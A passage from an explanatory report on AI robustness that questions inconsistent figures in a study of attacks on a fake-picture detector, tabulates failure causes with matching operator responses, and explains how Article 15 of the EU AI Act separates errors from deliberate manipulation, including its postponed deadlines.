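| A separate change for each picture | 0.705 | 78.0% |

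The attacks clearly did serious damage, but how much is uncertain. In a second analysis of the same detector and strip position, Budhkar and colleagues report that AUROC fell only to 0.938 and that the detector classified 35.6% of fakes as real. They don't explain why the two analyses differ. The first analysis also reports an overall accuracy of 88.5% under the strongest attack. If the detector missed 78% of fakes, that accuracy is possible only if fakes made up less than 15% of the pictures, but the paper describes the dataset as balanced.

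Budhkar and colleagues report no results for platform processing without an attack, so their study can't show how much of the drop in performance came from the processing and how much from the attack. Separating the two would require tests with neither, with processing alone, with an attack alone, and with both. A platform would have the same difficulty if its detector's accuracy fell, because any picture it receives back from users may have been compressed several times, and a few may also be attacks.

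### Matching the response to the cause

The methods above narrow down the cause, but an operator usually needs other evidence, such as a second photograph, new labels, or records of who sent each input.

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous input | High entropy, low surprise | Ask the user for clarification, or report the probabilities |
| Corrupted input | High surprise, but a second photograph looks normal | Ask for a new input, and abstain if there is none |
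| Unfamiliar but valid input | High surprise, and an expert can label it | Abstain, have the expert label it, and retrain on such cases |
| Mislabelled records | Reviewers reject the recorded labels of clear inputs | Relabel, then measure accuracy again |
| Faulty data pipeline | Missing or outdated values in the logs | Repair the pipeline |
| New mix of inputs | Alarm on the whole stream, while new labels fit the old relation | Reweight or retrain if accuracy has fallen |
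| Changed relation of label to input | New labels differ from old ones on similar inputs | Restrict use, collect labels and retrain |
| Deliberate manipulation | Many variants from the same accounts, or inputs that track changes in the model | Block the source and keep its inputs out of the training data |

Responding to the wrong cause can make the problem worse. If the operator of the music service retrains the model while listening data is missing, the model will learn from false zeros and may fail again once the pipeline works. Retraining on an attacker's inputs is even riskier, because it lets the attacker poison the model. Blocking users is a poor response to accidents, because it denies service to someone who only has a dirty lens.

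When the cause is unclear, the best first step is usually to have the model abstain or to restrict its use, because both limit the damage from accidents and attacks and are easy to reverse. But both need spare capacity, which Waymo lacked during the San Francisco power cut.

### Errors and attacks in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate manipulation, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks that providers must take measures against.

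So a blurred scan would normally fall under paragraph 4, and a picture that someone blurred to evade the system under paragraph 5. A provider of a high-risk system has to prepare for both, even if the cause of a particular failure is uncertain. But that uncertainty makes it harder to decide which safeguards were inadequate.

Neither duty applies yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products covered by other EU safety laws have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic and argues that they delay the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them.
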